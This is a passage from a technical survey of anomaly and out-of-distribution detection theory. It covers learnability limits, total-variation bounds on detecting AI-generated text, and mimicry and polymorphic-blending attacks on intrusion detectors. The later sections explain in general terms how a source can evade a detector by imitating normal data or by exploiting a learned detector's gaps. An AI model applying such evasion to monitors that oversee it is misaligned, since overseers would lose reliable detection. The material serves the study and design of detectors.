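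This objection seems decisive against the principle as a rule for detectors that learn only from normal data. The analogy with classification fails because labels stay attached to their objects when the coordinates change, so a classifier can recover the rule from them. A detector without labelled anomalies has only the shape of the data in the coordinates it receives. Those coordinates can encode knowledge. If a cutting machine errs by a few millimetres in either direction, side length describes the cubes better than volume does, and a detector that ignored the difference would lose this knowledge. Le Lan and Dinh also conclude that designers should build prior knowledge in explicitly, so the dispute is mostly about whether to trust the default coordinates at all when nobody has justified them.

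### The measure in the denominator

A density is always a ratio of probability to size. Formally, it is the derivative of the probability distribution P with respect to a reference measure, which assigns a size to every region. For continuous data, the default measure is ordinary volume in the chosen coordinates, so changing the coordinates changes which regions count as large. For cubes with sides between 1 and 3 cm, those with sides longer than 2 cm occupy 50% of the possible range by side length, 73% by volume and 25% by the reciprocal of side length.

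The low-density rule assumes that anomalies are spread evenly, and the reference measure determines what "evenly" means. A designer who scores cubes by their density in volume assumes that nearly three-quarters of anomalous cubes have sides above 2 cm. Le Lan and Dinh recommend making this assumption explicit by replacing volume with a background distribution b and scoring inputs by b(x)/p(x). A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Researchers have used either the distribution implied by an image compressor or a model trained on a large, mixed collection of images as the background. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020) found the evidence for such ratios convincing and noted that low-level features dominate the likelihood. A ratio can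 cancel whatever low-level features the normal and background images share. But b is a guess about Q, and the score is optimal only if it ranks inputs as it would with Q's true density in place of b.

The probability that an input is an anomaly, given its value, is also independent of coordinates, but computing it requires q and the share of anomalies. According to appliedAI TransferLab, designers who lack both usually assume that anomalies are rare, overlap little with normal data and are not too concentrated in space. These assumptions result in a density score again, and how concentrated the anomalies are in space also depends on the coordinates.

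*On Gradients of Deep Generative Models for Representation-Invariant Anomaly Detection* keeps the generative model but scores inputs using the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. This gradient does not depend on the representation, because a change of coordinates only adds a term to the log-likelihood that doesn't involve the parameters, and that term vanishes in the derivative. The gradient still depends on which parameters the model has, so the designer's assumption about anomalies moves from the coordinates to the choice of model.

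### The cost of extra attributes

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) show in *No Free Lunch* that including every attribute that could reveal an anomaly can make anomalies harder to detect. In their model, normal inputs have d independent standard normal attributes, and anomalies differ only by a shift of Δ in one of them. The density score ranks inputs by the sum of their squared attributes. The shift raises the average sum by Δ², and the standard deviation of the sum for normal inputs is √(2d). The average anomaly is therefore Δ²/√(2d) standard deviations above the normal average, and this gap shrinks as d grows.

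A shift of 5 standard deviations adds 25. With the threshold set to reject 5% of normal inputs, the results are as follows:

| Attributes | Shift of the score, in spreads | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 96% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 5.6% |

For large d, Reiss and colleagues prove that the gap between power and false-positive rate shrinks as 1/√d. The anomaly is just as extreme in its own attribute, but random variation in the other attributes masks it.

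The rate applies to the sum of squares, and other ways of combining attributes give different results. A detector that uses only the largest deviation catches about 84% of the same anomalies at d = 1000, with the same 5% false positive rate. If anomalies instead shift all 1,000 attributes by half a standard deviation, this detector catches only about 18% of them, while the sum of squares catches 99.9%. So a designer has to guess both how many attributes an anomaly will affect and which ones.

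Real data show the same pattern. Reiss and colleagues treated the medical records of healthy patients as normal and those of patients with diabetes as anomalies, and scored each patient by the distance to the nearest healthy ones. They added eight attributes in order of relevance. The AUC rose up to the fourth attribute and fell with each one after that. But someone who doesn't yet know which disease to look for can't rank the attributes by relevance.

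They then tested image features from large pretrained networks. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, they treated one kind of hair or beard as normal and the others as anomalous. With features from the DINO network, nearest-neighbour scoring had an average AUC of 0.58, while a linear classifier trained with examples of the anomalies reached 0.89. The features therefore contained most of the necessary information, but the nearest-neighbour score gave it too little weight relative to everything else they describe. On another set of faces, the same method detected a new person almost perfectly but reached an AUC of only 0.60 for a new facial expression.

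Training a network on labels for an attribute helps it detect novelty if that attribute is the one that matters. In tests on car images, training on labels for the car model gave an AUC of 0.97 for detecting unfamiliar models. Training on labels for the viewing angle instead reduced it to 0.67.

### Scores taken from a classifier

Many detectors reuse a classifier that already sorts normal inputs into classes, instead of modelling P. Some measure how far an input's features (the numbers in the network's last layer before the output) are from those of the training data. Others measure how uncertain the classifier's predicted label is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a designer cannot tell from either quantity whether the input came from another distribution.

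A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because training had not required it to tell them apart. A standard distance-based score had an AUC of 0.537.

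Even when the features separate anomalies from normal inputs, the score has to weight them correctly. Li and colleagues tested four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each set of anomalies, they kept only the directions in feature space that were most useful for detecting it. This raised the AUC of the distance-based score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the anomalies themselves to choose the directions, and the choice did not carry over to other kinds of anomaly. For one classifier, the 32 directions that helped most with objects from unfamiliar classes made detection worse for textures and for wildlife photographs. These learned features therefore have the same problem with extra attributes as features chosen by hand.

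Uncertainty scores don't separate uncertainty about an image's label from uncertainty about whether the image is normal. A classifier assigns a low-confidence label to a normal photograph that shows both a desk and a chair, but a high-confidence label to an anomaly that happens to have the features of a known class. In tests by Li and colleagues, uncertainty scores distinguished ImageNet photographs containing several objects from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUC of only around 0.6. Across 14 networks, score thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted more than 60% of anomalies on average.

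A larger training set can worsen anomaly detection by methods that rely on a model's uncertainty about its own parameters. With more normal data the parameters become better determined, so this uncertainty shrinks towards zero, even though anomalies remain just as possible. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew. Larger networks with broader training help, but slowly. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both normal and anomalous examples to estimate the best performance any feature-based detector could reach. For ImageNet against unfamiliar classes, the largest network they tried still fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate examples that a linear one cannot.

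They find that density models do not avoid the problem. When they fitted normal distributions to ImageNet features and then deliberately made the fit worse, detection improved at every step. This is stronger evidence than the gain of 0.02 found by Zhang and colleagues that a wrong model can do better. They recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Zhang and colleagues' result about undetectable sources means that this requires an assumption about that distribution.

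The most direct way to supply the assumption is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained one to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups or skyscrapers.

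## What can be learned from normal examples alone

A designer rarely knows P and usually has only a sample of normal data. A question in learning theory is whether any procedure, using any score, can produce a good detector from enough normal examples.

### The learning problem

Fang and colleagues define a domain as a pair of distributions P and Q, together with the share π of anomalies among incoming data. The domain space is the set of domains that the designer considers possible. The hypothesis space is the set of accept-or-reject rules that the learner may choose from. The risk of a rule is the share of incoming inputs that it gets wrong:

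risk = (1 − π) · false-positive rate + π · (1 − power).

The learner gets n examples from P and none from Q, then picks a rule. OOD detection is learnable if some procedure's expected risk is within ε(n) of the risk of the best rule in the hypothesis space. The bound ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows and be the same for every domain.

In ordinary classification, the learner sees labelled examples of both kinds, and learnability depends on the VC dimension of the hypothesis space. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that rules in the space can label in every possible way. Suppose each rule accepts the numbers in one interval and rejects all others. Given two points, an interval can accept both, only the left one, only the right one, or neither. Given three, no interval can accept the outer two and reject the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. If the rules may accept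 any set of numbers, the VC dimension is infinite. When it is finite, a rule that fits a large enough labelled sample does nearly as well as possible on new data, whatever the distribution, but OOD detection has no such distribution-free guarantee.

### One rule for every share of anomalies

Since π is unknown, the learner has to settle on one rule that is nearly the best for every π. The risk of a fixed rule follows a straight line as π goes from 0 to 1. The lowest risk that any rule achieves, plotted against π, is the lower edge of all these lines, and this edge may bend. A single rule can follow it all the way only if it is straight. Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition:

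lowest risk = (1 − π) · lowest false-positive rate + π · lowest miss rate,

where the miss rate is 1 minus the power, and the two minima on the right may come from different rules. They prove that for a single P and Q with π unknown, detection is learnable exactly when the condition holds.

The linear condition fails when the normal distribution P and the anomaly distribution Q overlap. Suppose P produces a or b with probability ½ each, and Q produces b or c with probability ½ each. Accepting everything gives no false positives, and rejecting everything misses no anomalies, so the condition requires a single rule with zero risk. But a rule that accepts b misses half the anomalies, and one that rejects b rejects half the normal inputs. If normal and anomalous inputs are equally common, the lowest possible risk is 0.25. If 10% of inputs are anomalies, accepting b gives a risk of 0.05 and rejecting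 it gives 0.45. At 90%, the two figures swap, so even a designer who knew both P and Q could not choose the better rule without knowing the share of anomalies.

The impossibility theorem for all domains follows from cases like this one. If the domain space contains every domain, OOD detection is not learnable with any hypothesis space that offers at least two different accept-or-reject rules. Part of the difficulty is that the theorem's measure of success depends on π, which is unknown. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) points out that detection can be learnable despite overlap when π is known. A designer who fixes a tolerable false-positive rate does not need π.

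The problem remains when performance is measured by the AUC, which does not depend on π. Fang and colleagues published their results on risk in 2022 and added the AUC in the 2024 journal version. Suppose again that P produces a or b equally often, and that anomalies are either always a or always b. A score that ranks a as more novel has an AUC of 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Ranking b as more novel reverses these figures, and a tie gives 0.5 in both cases. A designer who knew which anomaly to expect could reach 0.75 in either case, but cannot learn this from normal examples.

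### Disjoint supports

Suppose the designer knows that the supports of P and Q don't overlap. Each rule accepts an interval, P produces 1 or 3 equally often, and Q always produces 2. Accepting everything still gives no false positives, and rejecting everything still misses no anomalies, but no interval contains 1 and 3 without 2. The lowest total error at equal shares is again 0.25, this time because the hypothesis space lacks the right rule.

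Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over all domains where normal and anomalous data have disjoint supports if the hypothesis space has a finite VC dimension, at least one rule rejects each point, and there is no limit on how many points a rule can accept. Any space with a finite VC dimension lacks some of the rules needed to separate normal data from anomalies across all these domains.

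This theorem normally applies to neural networks, because a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, has a finite VC dimension once its size is fixed. If the set of possible inputs is finite, however, a large enough network can express every rule. Fang and colleagues therefore prove that some fully connected architecture makes detection learnable in the disjoint case if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The same holds for detectors that apply a threshold to common confidence scores computed from a network's outputs.

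If normal and anomalous inputs have disjoint supports, a learner that accepts exactly the inputs in its training set never accepts an anomaly. After n normal examples, it rejects on average at most about 0.37·k/n of normal inputs, where k is the number of possible inputs. If k is 1,000, then 10,000 examples bring the average false-positive rate below 4%. Digital images are also finite in number, but for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, k is about 10^1888, which is far too large for the bound to be useful in practice.

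Fang and colleagues also find narrower domain spaces in which detection is learnable. If P is one of finitely many distributions and inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each P, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error on both normal data and anomalies, for every Q that may accompany that P. Detection is also learnable if the hypothesis space is not too complex and contains a perfect rule for every domain, and if an equal mixture of P and Q has a density between 1/b and b relative to a fixed finite measure. The density bound implies that a region without normal data must contain anomalies, and that no small region can contain many.

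### Fixed and open-ended sample sizes

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every domain in the space. It is non-uniformly learnable if a learner that decides when to stop drawing examples always stops eventually and reaches the desired accuracy and confidence. The number of examples it needs can vary by domain, with no limit that has to hold for all of them.

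Suppose a warehouse receives goods with serial numbers from 1 to n. One number is forbidden, and the rest are genuine and equally common. The designer knows neither n nor the forbidden number. If n is 200 and the learner sees 99 genuine items, accepting unseen numbers lets the forbidden one through, but rejecting them turns away at least 100 of the 199 genuine numbers. More examples would help, but for any fixed sample size, a large enough n causes the same problem.

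A learner that can choose when to stop does better. It accepts only numbers it has seen, and it keeps drawing examples until it accepts almost all new normal ones. If it accepts 59 new normal examples in a row, its false-positive rate is probably below 5%, since a higher rate would produce that result less than one time in twenty. The learner has to make this check stricter each time it repeats it, to keep the total chance of a lucky pass small.

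The no-free-lunch theorem of Garov and Chaudhuri generalizes the warehouse argument. They say that a domain space shatters a set of points if every division of the set into normal and anomalous points matches the supports of some domain. If the space shatters arbitrarily large sets and allows any distribution of probability within the supports, detection is not uniformly learnable. The proof uses 3N points, of which 2N are normal and N are anomalous, and a learner that sees N examples. At least N normal points then remain unseen among the N anomalous ones. If π is the proportion of inputs that are anomalies, accepting all the unseen points gives a risk of π, and rejecting them gives a risk of at least (1 − π)/2. No learner can therefore keep its expected risk below the smaller of these values on every domain. When at most a third of inputs are anomalies, the smaller value is π, which is also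 the risk of a detector that accepts everything.

Disjoint supports are not enough even for non-uniform learning. Suppose normal inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the learner stops after 10,000 examples. Now remove a gap one millionth wide from the interval, move its probability to the point 3, and let the anomaly distribution Q always produce a single point in the gap. In 99% of cases, this change affects none of the 10,000 examples, so the learner picks the same rule. To be safe against every possible gap, it would have to reject nearly the whole interval, which would mean rejecting nearly all normal inputs if there is no gap. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learner keeps its expected risk below π(1 − π) on every domain with disjoint supports. With 10% anomalies, this bound is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 risk of accepting everything.

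The same construction disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension suffices for learnability if, for each domain, some rule comes close to the lowest error of both kinds. The counterexample uses rules that accept the interval from 0 to 1 and the point 3, with exactly one point left out. These rules can label a single point either way but can never reject two points, so their VC dimension is 1. For each domain in the construction, one of these rules makes no errors, yet detection is not learnable. (The printed rules omit the point 3, where some normal data may fall, but adding it repairs the example.) When every domain has a perfect rule in the hypothesis space, learnability depends only on the domain space.

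### Accepting only what cannot be an anomaly

Garov and Chaudhuri base their positive results on what they call the maximal zero OOD risk procedure. Given a sample, the learner lists every domain in the space that could have produced it. It then accepts an input only if none of these domains has anomalies at that point. The true domain is always on the list, so a small or unrepresentative sample can cause false positives, but the learner never accepts a point in the support of Q.

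Suppose the designer knows that the supports of P and Q are more than τ apart. Then every point within τ of a normal example is safe to accept, so the learner accepts those points and rejects all others. If the target set also lies more than τ from the support of P, no search can find an accepted anomaly, even with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the detector.

The results of Garov and Chaudhuri for different assumptions are:

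| Assumption about the supports and densities | Sample size fixed in advance | Learner decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Supports more than τ apart | Learnable if P's support has a known maximum width | Learnable |
| Disjoint supports, smooth density for P or for Q | Learnable if P's support has a known maximum width | Learnable |
| Disjoint supports, convex support for P | Not learnable in two or more dimensions | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |
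| Disjoint supports, convex support and a density for P | Not learnable in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum width | Learnable |

A density is "smooth" here if it is Hölder continuous, meaning that its values at any two points x and y differ by at most C·|x − y|^γ for known constants C and γ. If Q has a smooth density and the supports are disjoint, that density is zero at every normal input and can only rise gradually around it. A learner that accepts small cells containing its examples therefore accepts few anomalies, though possibly some. If P has a smooth density, normal data must thin out near the edge of its support. The learner then accepts only cells that contain many examples, and with high probability it accepts nothing outside the support of P.

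A support is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the learner knows that the support is convex, it can safely accept the convex hull of its examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. In one dimension, the hull is everything between the smallest and largest example. In two dimensions, if almost all the normal data lie on the edge of a disc, the hull of any finite sample from the edge is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so the detector would reject nearly every new normal input. If P has a density, the edge has probability zero and the hull eventually covers almost all the data as the sample grows. But a density can be concentrated in an arbitrarily thin ring, so no fixed sample size is enough for every density.

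### The price in examples

For supports more than τ apart, the sample size comes from dividing the space into M cells whose diagonal is at most τ. One example anywhere in a cell makes the whole cell safe to accept. Cells that each hold less than ε/M of the normal data can be ignored, because together they hold less than ε. The chance that N examples all miss a particular larger cell is at most e^(−εN/M). With

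N = (M/ε) · ln(M/ε)

examples, the chance of missing any of the larger cells is at most ε.

A unit square contains 100 cells of side 0.1. At ε = 5%, the formula gives about 15,200 examples. A unit cube in 20 dimensions contains 10^20 such cells, and the formula gives about 10^23 examples. The diagonal of a cell also grows from 0.14 to 0.45, so the anomalies must be about three times as far from normal data. Keeping the distance at 0.14 would require about 10^30 cells.

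Normal data may occupy only a small part of the cube, and the learner needs no examples from cells where P has no probability. But a designer who knows only the distance τ cannot assume that the normal data are so confined. A cube in 20 dimensions has 1,048,576 corners, each at least 1 away from every other. If any set of corners may be normal and the rest anomalous, then by the no-free-lunch argument 349,525 examples are too few, even though the normal and anomalous supports are a side length apart. In 100 dimensions, 10^29 would be too few.

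Knowing the shape of the normal region can reduce the number of examples needed far more than a wide separation can. Suppose each of 20 measurements has its own unknown lower and upper limit, and anything outside these limits is an anomaly. The normal region is then a box, and the learner accepts the smallest box that contains its examples. This box lies inside the true one, so it contains no anomalies. The learner rejects normal data only in the gaps between the 40 faces of its box and those of the true box. About 5,350 examples are enough to keep the rejected share below 5% with 95% confidence, however the data are distributed inside the true box.

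### Learning from positive examples

The box is an example of learning from positive examples alone, a problem much older than the current work on OOD detection. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025), Natarajan was the first to study it, in 1987, and he considered learners that never accept a negative example. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) connects this problem to OOD detection. The normal region is an unknown member of a class of sets, the learner sees examples only from inside it, and the learner's errors count both inside and outside the region.

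The safe rule is again to accept only what the sample forces the learner to accept. This region, called the closure, is the intersection of all sets in the class that contain every example. By a classic theorem, a class is learnable from positive examples if and only if the finite intersections of its sets have a finite VC dimension. Boxes meet this condition because the intersection of two boxes is either a box or empty. Half-planes do not, although their own VC dimension is only 3, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, which can pick out any subset of a finite set of points on a circle. Ben-David and colleagues also show that a finite VC dimension does not suffice even for non-uniform learning, which agrees with Garov and Chaudhuri's result.

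The closure often lies outside the original class. For example, the closure of a sample under half-planes is a convex hull. A "proper" learner, which must output a member of the class, may therefore have to accept some points that the sample does not justify. Suppose the normal region is a known set A plus one unknown point from an infinite list. A proper learner must include an extra point and may choose the wrong one. If it picks at random from 100 candidates, it accepts any particular wrong point with probability at most 1%. Ben-David and colleagues prove that randomized proper learning is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite and the class always allows the risk of accepting a wrong point to be spread in this way.

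*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) constructs a class of VC dimension 2 for which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute that a deterministic proper learner exists. This has little bearing on practical detectors, because three combinatorial conditions determine whether such a learner exists on countable domains, and the question does not arise if the designer may output A.

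Other kinds of data can replace some of these assumptions. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the related problem of deciding whether a language model's outputs all belong to an unknown set of correct statements. This is as hard as identifying the set when the detector has only correct examples, and identifying the set is impossible for many collections of sets. Detection always succeeds eventually if the detector has examples labelled correct or incorrect. Unlabelled data collected during deployment are a weaker substitute. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives a method with guarantees for recalibrating detectors on such data, and a matching impossibility result.

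### A search against a learned detector

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that their negative results may be too pessimistic for practice, because the results allow an adversary to choose the domain, and benchmarks have no such adversary. But the theory is in one respect too optimistic about directed search, because its adversary chooses Q before the learner draws any examples, not after seeing the finished detector. For example, the randomized proper learner accepts each wrong point with a probability of at most 1%. A searcher who knows which extra point the learner picked can still send that one every time, unless it happens to be the right one.

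Guarantees that assume a smooth density for Q fail in the same way, because a searcher can choose to send only the few anomalies that fall in the accepted cells. Fang and colleagues assume bounded densities, which likewise rules out a source that keeps sending the same continuous input. But if P has a smooth density, or if the normal region is a box, the detector can reject any anomaly the searcher chooses outside the support or the box.

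The separation assumption protects the detector only while the target set stays more than τ from normal data. If an opponent can make a harmful input within τ of a training example, the detector always accepts it. More normal data then makes the detector easier to evade, because it accepts every input within τ of each new example. An opponent who can insert one example into the training data can also make the detector accept every input within τ of a point they choose.

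Normal examples alone cannot show whether the assumption holds, since the same sample is compatible with any value of τ. Distance may also have little to do with whether an input is anomalous. A photograph of a tablet with a hairline crack may differ from one of an undamaged tablet in a few dozen pixels, while two photographs of undamaged tablets under different lamps differ in every pixel. A designer can choose a τ small enough to exclude the cracked tablet, but will then need examples of undamaged tablets under nearly every kind of light. In 20 dimensions, halving τ multiplies the number of cells by about a million.

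## When the source of anomalies imitates normal data

A search against a learned detector exploits that particular detector's mistakes. An opponent who doesn't know the detector, or who expects the designer to replace it, can instead make the whole distribution Q resemble P. If Q is close enough to P, every detector fails, even one whose designer knows both distributions exactly.

### The total variation bound

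When P and Q overlap, a detector's false-positive rate and its share of missed anomalies add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance, TV, between them. Equivalently,

power − false-positive rate ≤ TV.

A randomized detector is equivalent to choosing at random among deterministic ones, so the bound also holds for its average performance. If TV is 0.1, a detector that rejects 5% of normal inputs catches at most 15% of anomalies.

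Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive a limit on the AUC from this. At a false-positive rate of a, the power is at most a + TV, and it can never exceed 1. The AUC is the average power over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, so averaging the ceiling gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With TV at 0.1, the maximum power rises from 0.1 to 1 as the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 0.9, then stays at 1. These two ranges contribute 0.495 and 0.1 to the AUC, which is therefore at most 0.595. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55, and checking essays for plagiarism with 90% power at a 1% false-positive rate requires at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues studied text written by language models, but their theorem holds for any two distributions.

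The total variation distance (TV) also sets a minimum for the best detector's AUC. Some detector has power that exceeds its false-positive rate by TV, and randomly mixing it with "accept everything" and "reject everything" gives an AUC of (1 + TV)/2. At a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUC lies between 0.55 and 0.595.

### What keeps Q away from P

Q has to stay in the target set T, so an opponent who brought TV down to zero by sending only normal inputs would gain nothing. Let P(T) be the share of normal inputs that fall in T. Since all anomalies fall in T, TV is at least 1 − P(T). The opponent reaches this minimum by sending the members of T in the same relative proportions as in normal data.

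Suppose a fraudster claims for lost luggage and finds only claims above £500 worth the trouble. If 10% of honest claims are that large, a fraudster who copies them in every detail is at a total variation distance of 0.9 from honest claims as a whole. An insurer who can reject at most 5% of honest claims should reject half of all claims above £500, chosen at random, which also catches half of the fraud. A fixed rule, such as rejecting claims for blue suitcases, would lead the fraudster to claim for black ones. In general, at a false-positive rate of a, the highest power the designer can guarantee is a/P(T), capped at 100%, where P(T) is the share of normal data that would serve the adversary's purpose (here, 10%).

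If no normal input falls in T, TV is 1 and a perfect detector exists in principle. The designer may still be unable to build it, either because they know too little about T or because telling its members apart from normal inputs would take too much computation.

An imitator usually has to learn P from samples, but this often gives a detector little protection. Suppose normal data have 100 equally common outcomes, and the imitator matches the frequencies it finds in 20,000 recorded inputs. The TV between its output and P is then about 0.03 on average. A detector designer who hasn't seen the recordings can't exploit even this difference when judging a single input, because a randomly chosen recording is itself a draw from P. Imperfect knowledge of P matters more when the imitator can't replay recordings and has to produce something new, such as an essay on a set topic.

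Sadasivan and colleagues tested how well models of different sizes imitate a source. They generated sequences of three tokens (units of text) from known random probabilities and trained small neural networks on 20,000 of them. The exact total variation (TV) distance between the learned and true distributions was smaller for larger networks. Nobody can compute this distance for real text, so they sorted tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. By this measure, larger versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, came closer to human web text than smaller ones. The second test is weaker evidence because grouping tokens can hide differences between two distributions. The true distance may be much larger than the estimate, and it may not fall when the estimate does.

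### Mimicry in intrusion detection

Computer security faced imitators long before language models existed. An intrusion detection system learns how a program or network normally behaves and raises an alarm when that behaviour changes. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), Wagner and Soto introduced the idea of a mimicry attack, in which an attacker disguises an intrusion to avoid detection. They developed a theoretical framework for evaluating detectors against such attacks, used it to break one published system, and confirmed the result on a working implementation.

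Attacks can mimic normal behaviour even when the two differ completely, because the detector sees only part of what happens. Many of these systems record a program's requests to the operating system. If a monitor logs only the type of each request, reading a password file may leave the same record as reading a price list. In that case, the TV between the records is 0 even though the TV between the behaviours is 1. No score computed from the records can increase the TV between them, because any event defined by the score is also an event defined by the records. The designer can log more detail, such as file names, but then needs more data to learn what is normal.

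An imitator who knows which statistics a detector uses only has to match P on those statistics. *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (Fogla and Lee, 2006) studies "polymorphic blending" attacks, in which the attacker gives each version of an attack packet the same statistics as normal traffic. Finding such a version can be computationally hard. If the attacker has to pick fragments whose byte counts add up exactly to a given profile, the task includes the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. This hardness is weak protection, because the attacker only has to get under the detector's threshold, not match the profile exactly, and only has to succeed on one instance, which may be easy.

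### A game with a minimum distance

A designer who can't say what the target set is might still assume that Q keeps some minimum distance from P. El-Yaniv and Nisenson solve the resulting game for a finite number of outcomes in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (2006). As in their unrestricted game, the designer sets the rejection probabilities r at a false-positive rate of a, and the opponent then chooses Q, but now D(Q‖P), the average of log(q/p) over anomalies, must be at least Λ. In their later paper, El-Yaniv and Nisenson say this constraint models an opponent who can't eavesdrop on legitimate users and so can't send only the most common outcomes.

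If the designer must use a deterministic detector, the best choice is to reject the least probable outcomes, up to the allowed false positive rate. This justifies rejecting low-density inputs, an approach that most of the literature had assumed was right without proof. The best randomized detector is also never more likely to reject a common outcome than a rarer one, and it treats equally probable outcomes alike.

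With logarithms to base 2, an opponent may send the same outcome every time if that outcome's probability under P is at most 2^(−Λ). If one of these outcomes is among those the detector rejects least often, the opponent sends only that outcome, and the designer can do no better than rejecting everything at the same rate a. Otherwise the opponent's best Q uses at most two outcomes. When it uses two, one is rarer than 2^(−Λ) and the other more common, in the proportion that makes the divergence exactly Λ. The designer then has only a limited number of pairs to consider, and choosing r to maximize the lowest detection rate over them is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

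Suppose one outcome has a probability of 90% under P and ten others have 1% each. The designer may reject 5% of normal inputs, and Λ is 2.4 bits. Sending only the common outcome gives a divergence of just 0.15 bits. The opponent's best mixture sends the common outcome half the time and a single rare one the other half:

½ · log₂(0.5/0.01) + ½ · log₂(0.5/0.9) ≈ 2.82 − 0.42 = 2.4.

Each of these detectors has a false-positive rate of 5%:

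| Detector | Worst-case power |
|---|---|
| Always reject five of the rare outcomes | 0% |
| Reject every outcome 5% of the time | 5% |
| Reject every rare outcome half the time | 25% |

The first detector fails because the opponent picks one of the other five rare outcomes. The third is optimal. If the designer could reject 9% of normal inputs, a deterministic detector would still accept one rare outcome and catch no anomalies, while the best randomized detector would catch 45% of them. At 10%, either kind can reject all ten rare outcomes and catch half of the anomalies, so randomization no longer helps.

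Concentrating rejections on the rare outcomes works in this example because they make up half of the anomalies but a tenth of normal data. In the earlier example with seventeen outcomes, they made up about 75% of the anomalies and 80% of normal data, so rejecting at random from all outcomes was just as good.

A test with 25% power still lets three out of four anomalies through. If the designer blocked any account after its first rejection, ten anomalies in a row would get through only 6% of the time, but ten normal inputs would also lead to at least one rejection 40% of the time. To benefit from repeated observations, the designer needs to test the batch as a whole.

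### Many inputs from one source

The main reply to the total variation bound is that a detector often sees many inputs from the same source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social media account that may belong to a person or a bot. One post may reveal very little, but a detector can use many posts from the account.

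Let TVₙ be the total variation distance between n independent inputs from P and n from Q. It can't fall as n grows, because a detector could always ignore the extra inputs. If P and Q differ at all, it approaches 1 as

TVₙ = 1 − e^(−nC + o(n)),

where o(n) stands for a term that grows more slowly than n. The constant C, called the Chernoff information, measures how easily repeated observations separate the two distributions.

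As an illustration, suppose each input is either 0 or 1. Normal sources produce a 1 half the time, and anomalous sources produce one 60% of the time, so the TV for one input is 0.1. The best detector counts the ones:

| Inputs | TVₙ | AUC allowed by the bound | Best AUC | Power at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.595 | 0.55 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 64% |
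| 400 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 99% |

The false-positive rate here is the share of normal sources, not single inputs, that the detector flags. The best AUC stays below the bound throughout. Chakraborty and colleagues claim that a likelihood-ratio detector reaches the bound for any two distributions, but in general the gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates equals TVₙ at only some false-positive rates.

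They put the number of inputs needed for a given AUC on the order of (1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − AUC)), so halving the TV distance quadruples the number. This number is enough for any pair of distributions, but some pairs need far fewer. In the example above, raising TVₙ to 0.9 takes about 270 inputs. If an anomalous source instead copies P 90% of the time and otherwise sends something that P never produces, the TV for one input is again 0.1, but 22 inputs are enough to raise TVₙ to 0.9.

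These results are compatible with the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues, which applies to a batch as well as to a single text. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), calls their conclusion pessimistic because it ignores both the number of texts and their length. The objection about number is fair, but the bound already accounts for length because TV compares distributions over whole texts, which may be easier to tell apart when the texts are longer. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) similarly treats the limit as one on the information in a particular observation.

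The likelihood-ratio detector needs to know Q, which a designer facing an imitator usually doesn't. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a batch test that needs only a model of P. A probabilistic circuit is a model that builds a joint distribution out of simpler ones by adding and multiplying them. Each node of the circuit gives a probability for some of the variables in an input. The test records these probabilities at selected nodes, averages them over a batch of T inputs, and measures the distance between the averages and their expected values under P. It rejects the batch if this distance exceeds

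√( tr(Σ)/T + z·√(2·tr(Σ²))/T ),

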